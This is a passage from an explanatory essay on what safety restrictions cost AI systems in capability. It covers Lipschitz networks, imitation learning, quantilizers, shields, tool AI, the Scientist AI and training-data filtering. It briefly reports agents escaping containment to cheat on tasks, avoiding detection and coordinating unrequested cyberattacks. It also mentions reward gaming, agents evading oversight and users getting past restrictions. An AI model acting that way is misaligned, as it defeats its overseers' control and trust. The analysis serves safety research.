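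Unrestricted networks also improve with size, and nobody has fitted scaling laws to matched pairs, so these results can't show whether the compute multiplier is growing or shrinking. But within LipNeXt, the gap between accuracy and certified accuracy grew from 17.6 to 21.7 points over the same range.

Enlarging a network can reduce its certified accuracy when data is scarce. On CIFAR-10 without generated images, enlarging LipNeXt from 64 to 256 million parameters raised certified accuracy from 71.2 to 73.2 percent at the standard radius but lowered it from 45.9 to 43.3 percent at three times that radius.

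### Any boundary, but not any margin

*Pay attention to your loss* (Béthune, Boissin and colleagues, 2021) shows that the restriction does not, in principle, exclude the best classifiers, so exclusion can't explain the lower accuracy the way it explains a linear classifier's failure on exclusive-or. If an ordinary network has Lipschitz constant L, dividing all its scores by L produces a network with a constant of 1. Both networks give the same answers because dividing by a positive number doesn't change which score is highest.

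They also prove a more direct version for two classes, under a mild technical condition. Their function gives an image's distance to the boundary between the classes, positive on one side and negative on the other. Moving an image by d changes this value by at most d, so the function has a Lipschitz constant of 1 however intricate the boundary is. To demonstrate this, they trained a 1-Lipschitz network to 99.96 percent accuracy on images with random labels.

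So the restriction adds no approximation error if only accuracy matters. But dividing the scores by L also divides the margins by L. A network with a margin of 10 and L = 1,000 becomes one with a margin of 0.01 and L = 1, and its certificate is about 0.007 in both cases. The guarantee is useful only if training also produces large margins.

The result applies only to classification. A network that predicts a quantity does lose every function steeper than the bound allows. The result also concerns functions in general, but engineers have to build them from restricted layers. According to Brau and colleagues, existing proofs that such networks can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function cover only networks with a single output. Even where a good network exists, it could be impractically large, as with monotone networks.

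Béthune and colleagues attribute these networks' reputation for inaccuracy to the training loss. The usual loss is low only when the scores are far apart, and a 1-Lipschitz network often can't produce such scores. Training therefore keeps widening the margins of images the network already gets right instead of correcting mistakes. Multiplying the scores by a constant before calculating the loss fixes this. With a well-chosen constant, a small 1-Lipschitz network reached 88.2 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10.

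The same constant controls the trade-off between accuracy and robustness. Large values favour accuracy, while very small values favour the average margin so strongly that the classifier does little better than guessing on some pairs of perfectly separable classes.

### Softer ways to get robustness

Multiplying the scores by 32 has the same effect as allowing L = 32, so Chiron and colleagues varied L directly. They tested networks of similar design on CIFAR-10, using a radius of 0.5 for attacks and 0.14 for certificates. The table also includes *adversarial training*, a soft method that trains an unrestricted network on images altered to fool it.

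| Network | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.0% | 0.3% | none |
| Adversarial training | 87.0% | 61.9% | none |
| L = 1 | 63.1% | 47.5% | 55.9% |
| L = 4 | 78.2% | 51.8% | 62.1% |
| L = 32 | 86.7% | 41.9% | 30.8% |
| L = 128 | 88.6% | 32.8% | 0.8% |

The network with the best certified accuracy here has ordinary accuracy about 15 points lower than the standard network's. Lowering L from 4 to 1 makes every measure worse, so a tighter bound isn't always safer under a fixed loss.

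Adversarial training scored higher under attack than every Lipschitz network, and it beat L = 32 by 20 points with nearly the same ordinary accuracy. Much of what a developer gives up by choosing a Lipschitz network is therefore due to requiring a proof of robustness rather than to robustness itself. The proof is also conservative. With L = 128, about a third of the images withstood attacks at 0.5, yet the certificates covered less than 1 percent even at 0.14. The advantage of a valid certified score is that no attack can lower it, whereas a stronger attack could lower the scores measured under attack.

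Randomized smoothing offers a guarantee without restricting the original network. It adds random noise to many copies of an image and takes a vote among the network's answers. The guarantee holds only with high probability, and each image can take thousands of runs or more. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (Massena, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) compared smoothing with Lipschitz networks on labelling every pixel of street scenes. The Lipschitz networks produced comparable certificates about 600 times faster. This speed could justify some loss of accuracy in a system that must react in real time, such as a car.

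### Why robust classifiers need more data

If suitable functions exist, training must be failing to find them. Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, trace the failure mostly to a shortage of data. They built a 1-Lipschitz architecture that could reach either 93.2 percent accuracy or 61.7 percent certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, depending only on the loss. Their networks could also fit the training images with large margins, but those margins didn't carry over to new images, a problem that learning theory calls estimation error.

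The explanation uses an artificial task. Each example has many large features, each +1 or −1, and one tiny feature whose sign always matches the label. The large features also determine the label, through an arbitrary rule that assigns a label to every combination. An ordinary learner can use the tiny feature and never make a mistake. A robust learner can't rely on that feature, because a tiny change to the input erases it, and must learn the arbitrary rule instead. With 26 large features there are 67 million combinations, and a million examples cover at most 1.5 percent of them. On the rest, the robust learner can only guess, even though a perfect robust classifier exists.

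Real photographs have some of this structure. Prach and Lampert removed the 512 directions in which CIFAR-10 images vary most, leaving about 2 percent of the variation. A standard network still reached about 85 percent accuracy on what remained, using faint patterns that robust classifiers can't use.

In their experiments, doubling the number of real training images added about 5 points of certified accuracy. Generated images seem to help less. In Lai and colleagues' results, adding 4 million generated images to CIFAR-10's 50,000 real images raised LiResNet's certified accuracy from 69.8 to 78.1 percent, or about 1.3 points per doubling of the training set.

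Adversarial training also takes a lot of computation at scale. Brau and colleagues cite a CIFAR-10 network that needed more than 10^21 operations to reach 74 percent accuracy under attacks limited by a different measure of image change. The scaling law from that work predicts that reaching its plateau of about 90 percent would take around 10^30 operations, a billion times as many. That network had no Lipschitz restriction, so robustness would still take a lot of computation if the restriction were removed.

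Lai and colleagues give more weight to the restriction itself. They prove that a low Lipschitz bound limits a network's ability to give every example a large margin at once, especially when the data set is large. They therefore use a loss that stops rewarding margins that are already large, and this raised LiResNet's certified accuracy on ImageNet from 35.3 to 36.6 percent. The two explanations are compatible. Data is the main limit on CIFAR-10, which is small enough for these networks to fit robustly. LipNeXt's steady improvement with width suggests that capacity still matters on ImageNet.

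Some tasks make the trade-off unavoidable. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes data in which the most accurate classifier combines many weak features that an attacker can reverse, so any robust classifier must ignore them and make more errors. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) argues that uncertainty in the labels also limits certified accuracy. That limit is probably high for everyday photographs because, as Prach and Lampert point out, people recognise objects accurately despite small changes.

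### What the certificate leaves out

A certificate proves that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. If a network confidently misclassifies a lorry as open sky, the certificate guarantees the same error on every nearby image. Certified accuracy counts only correct predictions, but calculating it requires the true labels, which nobody has when the system is in use.

The guarantee also covers only small distances. Turning one pixel from black to white changes the image by √3, or about 1.73, which is roughly twelve times the standard test radius. A sticker on a road sign would be much further outside that radius.

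Distance is also a poor guide to meaning. Adding "not" to an instruction is a tiny edit that should change the response completely, so correct responses would violate a strict limit on sensitivity. Brau and colleagues describe certificates for text that count edits instead of measuring distance, but these have the same problem. Standard attention layers also have no finite Lipschitz constant, and Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. The bound does not restrict a system's goals either, so an agent could satisfy it and pursue a harmful goal just as steadily.

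Even the narrow guarantee holds only if the software is correct. Brau and colleagues describe an audit of a widely used certification method in which researchers got the program to certify 98.42 percent of a set of handwritten digits at a radius of 1.58, then found adversarial examples within that radius for an even larger share of the digits. A common source of error is estimating a layer's constant with a procedure that approaches the true value from below, so stopping early makes every certificate too large. LipNeXt's low-precision arithmetic raises a similar concern, because the proof assumes exactly orthogonal matrices but the computer stores only approximate ones.

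## What does it cost to limit the policies an agent may follow?

An agent's actions, unlike a classifier's labels, change the situation it faces next, so a restriction that makes each decision slightly worse can make it fail a long task. If a task has 50 steps that must all succeed, and a restriction lowers the success rate of each step from 100 to 98 percent, the agent completes the task only 36 percent of the time. A restriction can also rule out an action that all the later steps depend on. For example, an assistant that may not spend money can do most of a repair, but it can't finish if it needs to buy a new part.

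### How small errors compound

The mathematics is clearest for imitation, in which an agent learns to copy an expert. The simplest method, *behaviour cloning*, treats each recorded situation as an input and the expert's action as its label. Suppose that in situations the expert encounters, the agent disagrees with the expert with probability e per step, and that each bad step adds at most 1 to the total loss. A mistake can take the agent into situations missing from the recordings, and in the worst case it never recovers.

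The chance of a first mistake at any given step is at most e, and a mistake at step t spoils at most the remaining T − t + 1 steps. Over T steps, the expected loss is therefore at most e(T + (T − 1) + … + 1), or eT(T + 1)/2. This is within the bound of eT² that Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell published in 2010. With e = 0.001, the expected loss can reach about 5 over 100 steps and 20 over 200. If the agent always recovered within five steps, the expected loss over 100 steps would be at most about 0.5.

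Later work found that this quadratic growth in loss is unavoidable in general. *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* (2020) gives an example in which the loss grows that fast. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that, in the worst case, letting the learner ask the expert what to do in new situations doesn't help. Many experiments have found that asking helps in practice, though *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) notes that they usually didn't separate this benefit from the effect of the training loss. A learner that knows exactly how actions change its environment can beat the quadratic rate, according to *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (2021).

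*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that when actions are continuous quantities, such as the force a robot applies, the loss can grow exponentially with the number of steps, not just quadratically, even when the training error is easy to reduce. Longer demonstrations don't prevent this.

More data can push an unrestricted imitator's e towards zero, but if a restriction adds approximation error, e has a floor, and the bound multiplies that floor by the square of the task's length. To keep the same bound on a task twice as long, e must be a quarter as large. However, the bound describes an agent that only copies, whereas an agent trained on reward can learn to make its errors where they matter least.

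### Picking at random from the better plans

A *quantilizer* limits how far an agent can depart from behaviour that people already trust. Jessica Taylor proposed it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, for cases where an agent's score leaves out something important. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a summary of Taylor's work, gives the example of an agent that is told to make money on the stock market and has no reason to avoid causing a crash.

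A quantilizer needs a score and a *base policy*, such as the plans a person might choose, weighted by how likely the person is to choose them. It works in three steps:

1. Rank the plans by score.
2. Keep the highest-ranked plans that together make up a fraction q of the base policy's probability.
3. Pick one of them at random, in proportion to their base probabilities.

The remaining plans had a total probability of q, so dividing each one's probability by q makes the total 1 again. No plan can therefore become more than 1/q times as likely as it was. With q = 0.1, a plan with a base probability of 0.001 has at most a 1 percent chance of being picked, however high its score.

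This also limits expected harm. Let D(a) be the base probability of plan a, Q(a) its probability under the quantilizer, and c(a) the nonnegative harm it does. The quantilizer's expected harm is the sum of Q(a)·c(a) over all plans. Since Q(a) is at most D(a)/q, this sum is at most 1/q times the expected harm of the base policy. The bound holds even if nobody knows which plans are harmful. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to picking an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten apple.

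Taylor proved that no other strategy with the same limit on harm does better, so any loss in score comes from the limit itself. To see how large the loss can be, suppose a plan consists of 20 separate choices, a person makes each one well half the time, and the score is the number of good choices. An unrestricted optimiser gets all 20 right.

| q | Limit on expected harm, relative to the person | Highest chance of a plan with base probability 0.001 | Average number of good choices |
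|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 1 times | 0.1% | 10.0 |
| 0.1 | 10 times | 1% | 13.9 |
| 0.01 | 100 times | 10% | 15.7 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 times | no limit | 17.2 |

Lowering q from 0.1 to 0.01 allows ten times as much harm but adds fewer than two good choices. The tradeoff is worse for longer plans. With 2,000 choices and q = 0.1, the quantilizer makes only about 52 percent of them well, compared with 69 percent when there are 20, because in almost every long plan a person might choose, close to half the choices are good.

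Applying a quantilizer to each choice separately would solve this problem, since every choice would be a good one. But the limits on harm would multiply, so three steps at q = 0.1 could allow 1,000 times the harm of the base policy, and 20 steps would leave no useful limit.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) predicts that quantilizers will reduce performance significantly, because they restrict all of an agent's planning, and says they are unlikely to be worthwhile. The example suggests that this prediction is right for long tasks. The report is more favourable to *myopic training*, which ignores outcomes beyond a set number of steps and so never rewards an elaborate long-term scheme. This method changes the training signal without limiting which policies the agent can represent.

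### Quantilizers in three games

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, tested quantilization on three tasks with deliberately flawed rewards. The quantilizers learned by behaviour cloning from the human recordings that scored highest on the flawed reward. Carey compared them with an agent that imitated all the recordings and with one trained only to maximise the flawed reward.

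| Task | Flawed reward | Result of maximising it | Quantilizers compared with imitation, on the true goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | Distance to the right | The car stays on the right-hand hill and doesn't go to the finish | Somewhat worse |
| Hopper | Forward lean | The robot leans forward and falls over | Much better with q = 0.01, little different with larger q |
| Video Pinball | Game score | The player traps the ball between two bumpers | Somewhat worse |

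The quantilizers beat the maximising agent on the true goal in all three tasks, but they clearly beat plain imitation only in Hopper. Carey had expected that win, because the recordings the Hopper quantilizers copied also did better on the true goal. But in theory quantilizers should have done best in Video Pinball, the only task the guarantee covered. The guarantee requires a cap on how far a plan's true value can exceed its score. Without one, hidden benefits in some of the person's plans can offset hidden harms in others, and selecting by score may keep the harms and drop the benefits.

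Lack of data may explain part of the poor result in Video Pinball. Carey had 380 recordings of that game, so q = 0.01 would leave about four to learn from. Carey chose incorrect rewards, so the experiments can't show how much reward a quantilizer gives up when the reward is correct.

### Blocking actions that break a formal rule

A *shield* is a program that checks an agent's actions and blocks any that would violate a written specification. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) describes the usual method. Engineers write the specification in temporal logic, a notation for statements about what may happen over time. Software converts the specification into an automaton, which tracks events by moving between a finite number of states. Some states count as safe, and a run that leaves them can never return.

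The shield has to act before a violation becomes unavoidable. If a robot is moving at three squares per step and can slow down by one square per step, it will cover three more squares (two, then one) before it stops, so the shield must make it brake while at least three squares are free. The shield therefore needs a model of how the robot moves and what else could happen around it.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) tested shields in several simulated tasks. The shielded agents performed at least as well as unshielded ones in every task and learned better in most, probably because the forbidden actions also led to poor reward and the shield kept the agents from wasting training on them.

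A shield reduces reward when breaking the rule would earn the agent more. In Min and Azizan's vehicle task, the hard limit raised the control cost by ruling out routes that had a lower control cost but broke the safety rules. Together, these results suggest that the loss depends far more on the task than on the shield.

According to the 2017 paper, the method's main downside is that it needs a model of which actions are unsafe. If the model is wrong, the shield can allow a violation. Engineers also have to be able to write the rule formally, which is easy for "never enter this area" but not for "never mislead the user".

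### Policies in the form of decision trees

A decision tree reaches an action through a series of simple tests, such as whether a pole leans more than two degrees to the right. Each path through the tree covers a box-shaped region of situations that all lead to the same action. A program can therefore check the policy region by region, which is much harder with a neural network.

Training a good decision tree from scratch is difficult. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018) reports that an earlier method failed even on cart-pole, a simple task of balancing a pole on a moving cart. Its own method, VIPER, first trains a neural network and then trains a tree to copy it. The resulting trees achieved perfect reward on the tasks tested, so the restriction caused no measurable loss there. But those tasks also couldn't reveal any advantage of a more flexible policy, because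 the trees already had the maximum score.

Compounding errors are again a problem when a tree copies a network. The tree can agree with the network 99 percent of the time and still drop the pole if it disagrees at the critical moments. *Neural-to-Tree Policy Distillation with Policy Improvement Criterion* (2021) therefore chooses the tree's tests to increase total reward instead of agreement with the network. In *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, Vos and Verwer (2024) train the tree directly on reward, without copying a network. Their trees were competitive with those made by imitation, but this comparison doesn't measure how far either kind falls short of a neural network.

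The tree's size is a harder problem. Suppose x and y range from 0 to 1, and the right rule is to push right whenever x is greater than y. A tree that tests one variable at a time has to approximate this diagonal boundary with a staircase. With 25 equal steps and 50 final regions, it makes the wrong choice in 1 percent of situations. Cutting that to 0.1 percent with the same design takes 500 regions. If errors compound quadratically with task length, a task twice as long needs a quarter of the error rate, and so a tree four times as large.

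A large decision tree may still be easy for a program to verify, but people can't follow it. Ringer and Tokic (2026) write that trees extracted from neural networks often remain too large for people to understand reliably. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, they study how to prune these trees after extraction.

### Should AI systems only give advice?

A much broader restriction would let a system predict or advise but leave every action to people. Holden Karnofsky, who proposed this kind of "tool AI", compared it to Google Maps, which suggests routes but doesn't drive the car. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern argues that such tools will lose to agents for two reasons.

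Human review puts an AI agent at an economic disadvantage that grows as the agent gets faster. If an AI does nine hours of work on a project and a person spends one hour checking it, removing the person saves 10 percent of the time. If the AI becomes ten times faster, its work takes 0.9 hours, and removing the person saves 53 percent. Review may also become less useful as AI improves. Gwern gives the example of chess teams that combined people with computers, where the human contribution had become a source of mistakes by around 2007.

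The other reason is that acting helps a system learn. Suppose a cutoff lies somewhere among 1,000 positions, and each test shows whether it is above or below a given point. A learner that chooses its tests can halve the range each time and find the cutoff in ten tests, while one that receives random examples needs on the order of 1,000. Gwern applies this reasoning to choosing training data, designing networks and deciding how long to compute, and expects the advantage of agents to grow with scale.

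Gwern also offers a short proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, because an agent can always decide not to act. This is the same as the argument that a restriction can never lower approximation error, and it has the same weakness of not showing how large the gap is. It also assumes, as Gwern acknowledges, that the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. The proof compares only performance, although the reason for choosing a tool is safety.

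*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) argues that general capability can come from many AI services, each focused on a task. Some of these services may be agents, but none needs broad control. Drexler expects competition to favour automating "tactical" decisions, such as steering a vehicle or trading shares, where speed matters. In strategy, quality matters more than speed. A system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options, so people lose little by making the final choice.

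Drexler also separates the process that develops an AI system from the finished product. A development service could choose the training data and design the network for a translation system that never acts on anything. That answers much of Gwern's point about learning. Gwern even counts attention, the way a transformer selects which earlier text to use, as a kind of action, but a ban on outside actions would leave attention intact.

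### The Scientist AI

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues propose the *Scientist AI*, a powerful predictor with no goals. They argue that dangerous agency requires intelligence, the ability to affect the world, and goals. Their design keeps the intelligence and restricts the other two. A "world model" generates possible explanations of the data, and an "inference machine" uses them to estimate the probability that an answer is true.

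In theory, each question has one correct probability given the system's data and starting assumptions, so a perfectly trained system would have no freedom to pick an answer for its effect on the world. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) bases its arguments for both accuracy and safety on this property. A real network only approximates the correct probabilities, so even if the limit on the form of its output is hard, the absence of hidden goals depends on how well training works. LawZero, the organisation developing the system, therefore wants a training process that never gives the system feedback about the consequences of its answers.

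Bengio and colleagues argue that science doesn't need agents. If two theories predict different results for an experiment, a predictor can identify that experiment as informative, and people can run it. This would recover some of the benefit of choosing one's own data, though with the delay that Gwern describes in his economic argument. The Scientist AI is still under development, so nobody can yet compare its abilities with those of an agent trained with the same resources.

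The restriction is also easy to get around. Bengio and colleagues point out that a user could repeatedly ask what an agent would do to reach some goal and then carry out the answers. They propose using another copy of the Scientist AI to block requests that are too likely to cause harm and to check other companies' agents. But they say such a guardrail must be at least as capable as the system it guards. A developer would therefore have to pay for a second advanced system.

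### What does the spread of agents prove?

Gwern was right that developers would build agents. *Deep Research of Deep Research* (Yu, 2026) describes how applications of language models have broadened from answering questions to general-purpose agents. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, says this is because users want agents and building them makes business sense, which is the reason Gwern would expect.

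This supports the economic argument more than the claim that acting makes a system more intelligent. Testing that claim would require comparing tools and agents trained with equal data and compute, and sales figures are no substitute. Today's agents also got much of their knowledge from pretraining, in which a model predicts text it didn't choose, so their success is partly due to prediction.

The popularity of agents isn't evidence that they are safe. In September 2026, Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* described recent incidents in which agents escaped containment to cheat on tasks, tried to avoid detection and coordinated cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. A customer who saves time with an agent may bear none of the harm from such incidents, so demand for agents can grow even if the total harm outweighs the benefit.

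Drexler's model includes agents that perform limited tasks, so the spread of agents doesn't refute it. Stronger evidence against the model would be if organisations routinely let AI make their strategic decisions, even when people had time to choose among the options themselves.

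## Can the cost be confined to where the restriction is needed?

A limit on a network's weights, sensitivity or policies applies to everything the system does, including the many tasks that pose no danger. To avoid this, developers can keep one dangerous subject out of a model's training data, or they can build an expensive restricted system and use it only where a failure would be catastrophic. Experiments with the first approach have found very little loss of capability outside the removed subject, but removing data doesn't limit what the model can represent. The second approach could use a hard restriction, but it is still mostly a proposal.

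### Removing medicine from the training data

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to train language models that were bad at medicine and normal at everything else. Their models had between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters and were trained on educational web pages. Models this small are too weak to show any dangerous ability, so Rathi and Radford used medicine as a stand-in for more dangerous subjects.

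The usual method is to drop whole documents, which is imprecise. One document classifier flagged 18 percent of documents as medical, but only about half the tokens in those documents were medical. And 77 percent of all documents contained some medical tokens, so a document filter would still keep much medical text. Even small fragments can matter, since GPT-2 learned some basic French from phrases quoted in English documents.

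Rathi and Radford therefore filtered individual tokens:

1. They marked the medical tokens in a sample of documents, using features inside an existing language model that respond to medical content.
2. They trained a small classifier on this sample and ran it over the whole training set.
3. They trained new models that never had to predict the marked tokens. In one version, called *loss masking*, the model still read those tokens as context. In the other, called *removal*, a placeholder replaced them.

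In a news story about an injured footballer, for example, the model could learn from the account of the match but not from the description of the surgery.

To measure the effect, they compared each filtered model's loss on medical text with the losses of unfiltered models. With removal, the largest model did only as well on medical text as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the compute. With whole-document filtering, it matched one trained with about 1/30 of the compute. Both gaps grew with scale because filtering lowered the scaling exponent for medical text. A lower exponent is the most harmful kind of capability loss under most restrictions, but here the filtering was intended to weaken the model on medicine.

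The 7,000-fold figure is rough. If compute grows with the square of model size, as it does when data grows in proportion to size, the smallest model used about 1/900 as much compute as the largest, so the figure probably relies on extending the unfiltered curve below the range tested. The compute multiplier would be larger than 7,000, because the slowdown keeps growing as the filtered model gets more compute.

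On two medical exams, the filtered models scored about as well as guessing. When asked how adults get botulism, a form of food poisoning, one model gave bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes. Scores in other sciences and in non-scientific subjects barely changed, but scores in biology, the closest subject to medicine that Rathi and Radford wanted to keep, fell slightly. When they varied the share of tokens removed from 3 to 50 percent, stricter filters lowered performance in all areas, but token filtering always damaged biology less than document filtering did for the same damage to medicine.

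### Larger models and more dangerous subjects

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, used a simpler filter on larger models. They removed text related to biological threats, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. For most of the training data, the filter was a list of key terms, and it removed every document that contained at least two of them, which was 8.42 percent of documents. For the last 50 billion tokens, one version also used a classifier to keep documents that the list had flagged by mistake. Filtering took less than 1 percent of the training compute.

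The filtered models scored near chance on questions about the removed subject when they had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives. O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension. But they stopped training well before the models could compete with others of their size, and standard tests could miss small losses.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, also found the growing gap in language models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, while the loss on the subjects they kept stayed small. They suggest that small models improve on any subject mainly by learning how language works in general, which they can do from other text. Larger models have already learned that, so more of their improvement comes from facts specific to the subject. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues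 (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, removed viral proteins from the training data of models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters. On one test, the filtered models got 36 percent of the usual benefit of scale for viral proteins and 99 percent for other proteins.

Discarding useful text could become a bigger problem. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that the *Deep Ignorance* filter found 98 percent of the hazardous text, but only 44 percent of what it flagged was hazardous. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, 2026) studied filters meant to improve quality rather than safety, and found that with enough compute and a limited supply of text, it is best not to filter at all. Large models can learn something even from very noisy data. An 8 percent cut is small, though. Losing 8.42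 percent of the data at random would raise one part of the loss by about 3 percent under the scaling law that Finzi and colleagues used, in which that part shrinks as D^(−0.37), where D is the amount of data.

Filtering also removes the subject for every user, including the doctors and security researchers who need it. Roland and colleagues confined the restriction further by giving a model a small extra module for each sensitive subject. Text on virology, for example, always updates the virology module and only sometimes updates the rest of the network. The developer can then switch that module off for most users and leave it on for trusted ones. In their main experiment, one training run produced five versions of a model that closely matched five separately filtered models. Shilov and colleagues tested a related method on a small model trained on Wikipedia, and it slowed general learning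 by 6 percent.

### What a filtered model can still represent

A filtered model has the same hypothesis class as an unfiltered one with the same architecture. This is why filtering does so little damage to other capabilities, and also why it can't guarantee that the model will never learn what was filtered out. A language model trained without medical text can still learn medicine once it encounters some, whereas a linear classifier can't learn exclusive-or from any number of examples.

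A filtered model may encounter some of the removed information while in use. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could answer questions on the removed subject when a passage in the prompt supplied the information. A company that runs its own model can control which documents the model gets, but not after it releases the weights. Further training can also restore the knowledge. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* resisted this more than ten times as long as models with the best safeguards added after training, but Maiwald and colleagues found that recovery still took little compute compared with training a model from scratch.

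A model may also infer some of what the filter removed. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) found that the internal representations of a genetic-sequence model trained on filtered data still held predictive information about the excluded subject. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as an open question whether unsafe abilities can emerge in practice from data that passed a filter.

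These weaknesses could eventually reverse the favourable scaling trend. Rathi and Radford warn that a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that slip through, or from a handful it finds with a search tool. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, was much too weak to test this.

### Keeping expensive systems for the riskiest tasks

A developer who wants a stronger guarantee could restrict a whole system and use it sparingly. In *Can the Safety Tax Be Highly Concentrated?*, Gooen (2026) suggests that if catastrophic risk comes from a small share of tasks, a very expensive system could handle those while ordinary models do the rest. Gooen argues that people usually assume instead that a safety measure has to apply to everything an AI does.

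Suppose 1 percent of tasks need 100 times as many resources as before. A hundred tasks that each needed one unit now need 99 + 100 = 199 units, so the total roughly doubles. In general, if a share f of the work needs k times as many resources, the total is multiplied by 1 + f(k − 1).

| Share of work done by the restricted system | 10 times the cost | 100 times | 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.01 | 1.10 | 2.00 |
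| 1% | 1.09 | 1.99 | 10.99 |
| 10% | 1.90 | 10.90 | 100.90 |

Gooen's own example, 0.1 percent of actions at 100 times the cost, adds about 10 percent.

How much a restriction on risky tasks increases total computation depends on the share of computation those tasks use, not on their number. Risky tasks are likely to be longer than average, since they include work such as developing new AI systems. Suppose the riskiest 1 percent of tasks each need ten times as much computation as the others, so that they make up 9 percent of the total. If the restriction multiplies the computation they need by 100, the total grows by a factor of about 10, compared with about 2 if all tasks had needed the same amount.

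The arithmetic also leaves out training, which costs the same however rarely anyone uses the system. On the estimate by Gao and colleagues, a sparse model comparable to a $100 million ordinary one would take at least $10 billion to train. Suppose the ordinary model also costs $100 million to run over its lifetime. Sending 1 percent of its work to the sparse model would add only about $99 million in running costs, but total spending would still rise from $200 million to about $10.3 billion. (Training bridges between a sparse model and an ordinary one for a single kind of behaviour is one way to concentrate the training cost as well.)

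Gooen's argument therefore works best for measures whose cost depends on use. Gooen suggests that the easiest way to spend 100 times as much is to add checks while the system runs, such as having several models review each action. But these checks are not a hard restriction, because the model doing the work can still represent everything it could before.

### Can anyone recognise the risky tasks?

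Suppose a classifier sorted tasks as accurately as the *Deep Ignorance* filter sorted documents, finding 98 percent of the dangerous ones but being right about only 44 percent of those it flagged. If 1 percent of tasks were dangerous, it would flag about 2.2 percent of all tasks. If each flagged task cost 100 times as much to handle, the total cost would rise 3.2-fold, compared with about twofold for a classifier that made no errors. That may be tolerable. The missed tasks are a bigger concern, because 200 dangerous tasks in every million would go to the ordinary system. The share missed would probably be higher if someone wanted to misuse the system, because they could disguise a dangerous task or split it into harmless-looking steps.

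It isn't obvious how to rank tasks. A commenter on *Can the Safety Tax Be Highly Concentrated?* asked whether the "top" tasks are the riskiest ones or the ones that need the most capable models, and pointed out that developers already use classifiers to screen prompts for dangerous use. The reply was that classifiers mostly catch openly hazardous requests, while the proposal also covers ordinary work with high stakes, such as changes to an important database.

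Sorting by task works better against accidents and misuse than against an AI system with harmful goals of its own. Such a system could do damage during any task that gave it enough access. In the incidents Bengio described in September 2026, agents escaped containment to cheat on their tasks, so the danger came from how they pursued the tasks rather than from the tasks themselves. Gooen accepts that the proposal fails if risk is spread widely across tasks, but doesn't expect that.

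Gooen's other suggestion seems more promising. A company gives a few trusted people access to its bank account, and everyone else has to send them a request. Developers could similarly let only the restricted AI take certain actions, such as changing another model's weights. Nobody then has to recognise a dangerous task in advance, because an ordinary model can't complete it without the restricted one. This still depends on listing the dangerous actions correctly and on security good enough to stop a capable model from getting access anyway.

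### Can the restricted system do the work?

Gooen's examples of critical tasks include developing and deploying frontier language models, which is some of the hardest work given to AI. A restricted system may be unable to do it however much compute it uses. For example, the most ambitious readable model that Gao and colleagues propose would only match GPT-3, from 2020. Spending 100 times as much is only an option if the extra compute provides the missing ability.

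The measures that could handle the hardest tasks today, such as extra review of an ordinary frontier model, don't give the guarantee of a hard restriction, while the systems with the strongest restrictions are far too weak for those tasks. A restricted system might still be able to approve work that it couldn't do itself, as Lean's proof checker can verify proofs that it couldn't find. That requires a precise statement of what counts as acceptable, which few high-stakes tasks have.

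### Do dangerous abilities come apart from useful ones?

Medicine and virology are well suited to filtering because they depend on specific facts that appear in a limited set of documents. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for such knowledge but not for tendencies such as producing toxic text or going along with harmful requests, which don't require precise knowledge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly finds that filtering seems to work better for broad domains of knowledge than for narrower behaviours.

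Cybersecurity is harder to separate than medicine. Finding a flaw in a program is the first step in both attacking and repairing it, and a model learns much of what it needs for both tasks from ordinary code. Roland and colleagues included cybersecurity among their removable subjects, but they measured how well the model predicted papers on the subject, not whether it could break into a computer. They acknowledge that when a dangerous ability overlaps heavily with a useful one, it may be impossible to separate them cleanly by any method.

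When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, it said it had experimented during training with selectively reducing the model's cyber abilities. It also added safeguards to detect and block risky requests.

The abilities that would make a misaligned agent dangerous are probably even harder to isolate. To run a long project, an agent needs to plan, write software and anticipate how people will react, and a misaligned agent would use the same abilities to evade oversight. A developer could filter out text about particular monitoring methods, but removing the general abilities would remove most of the reason for building the agent.

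## Will developers keep a costly restriction when they compete?

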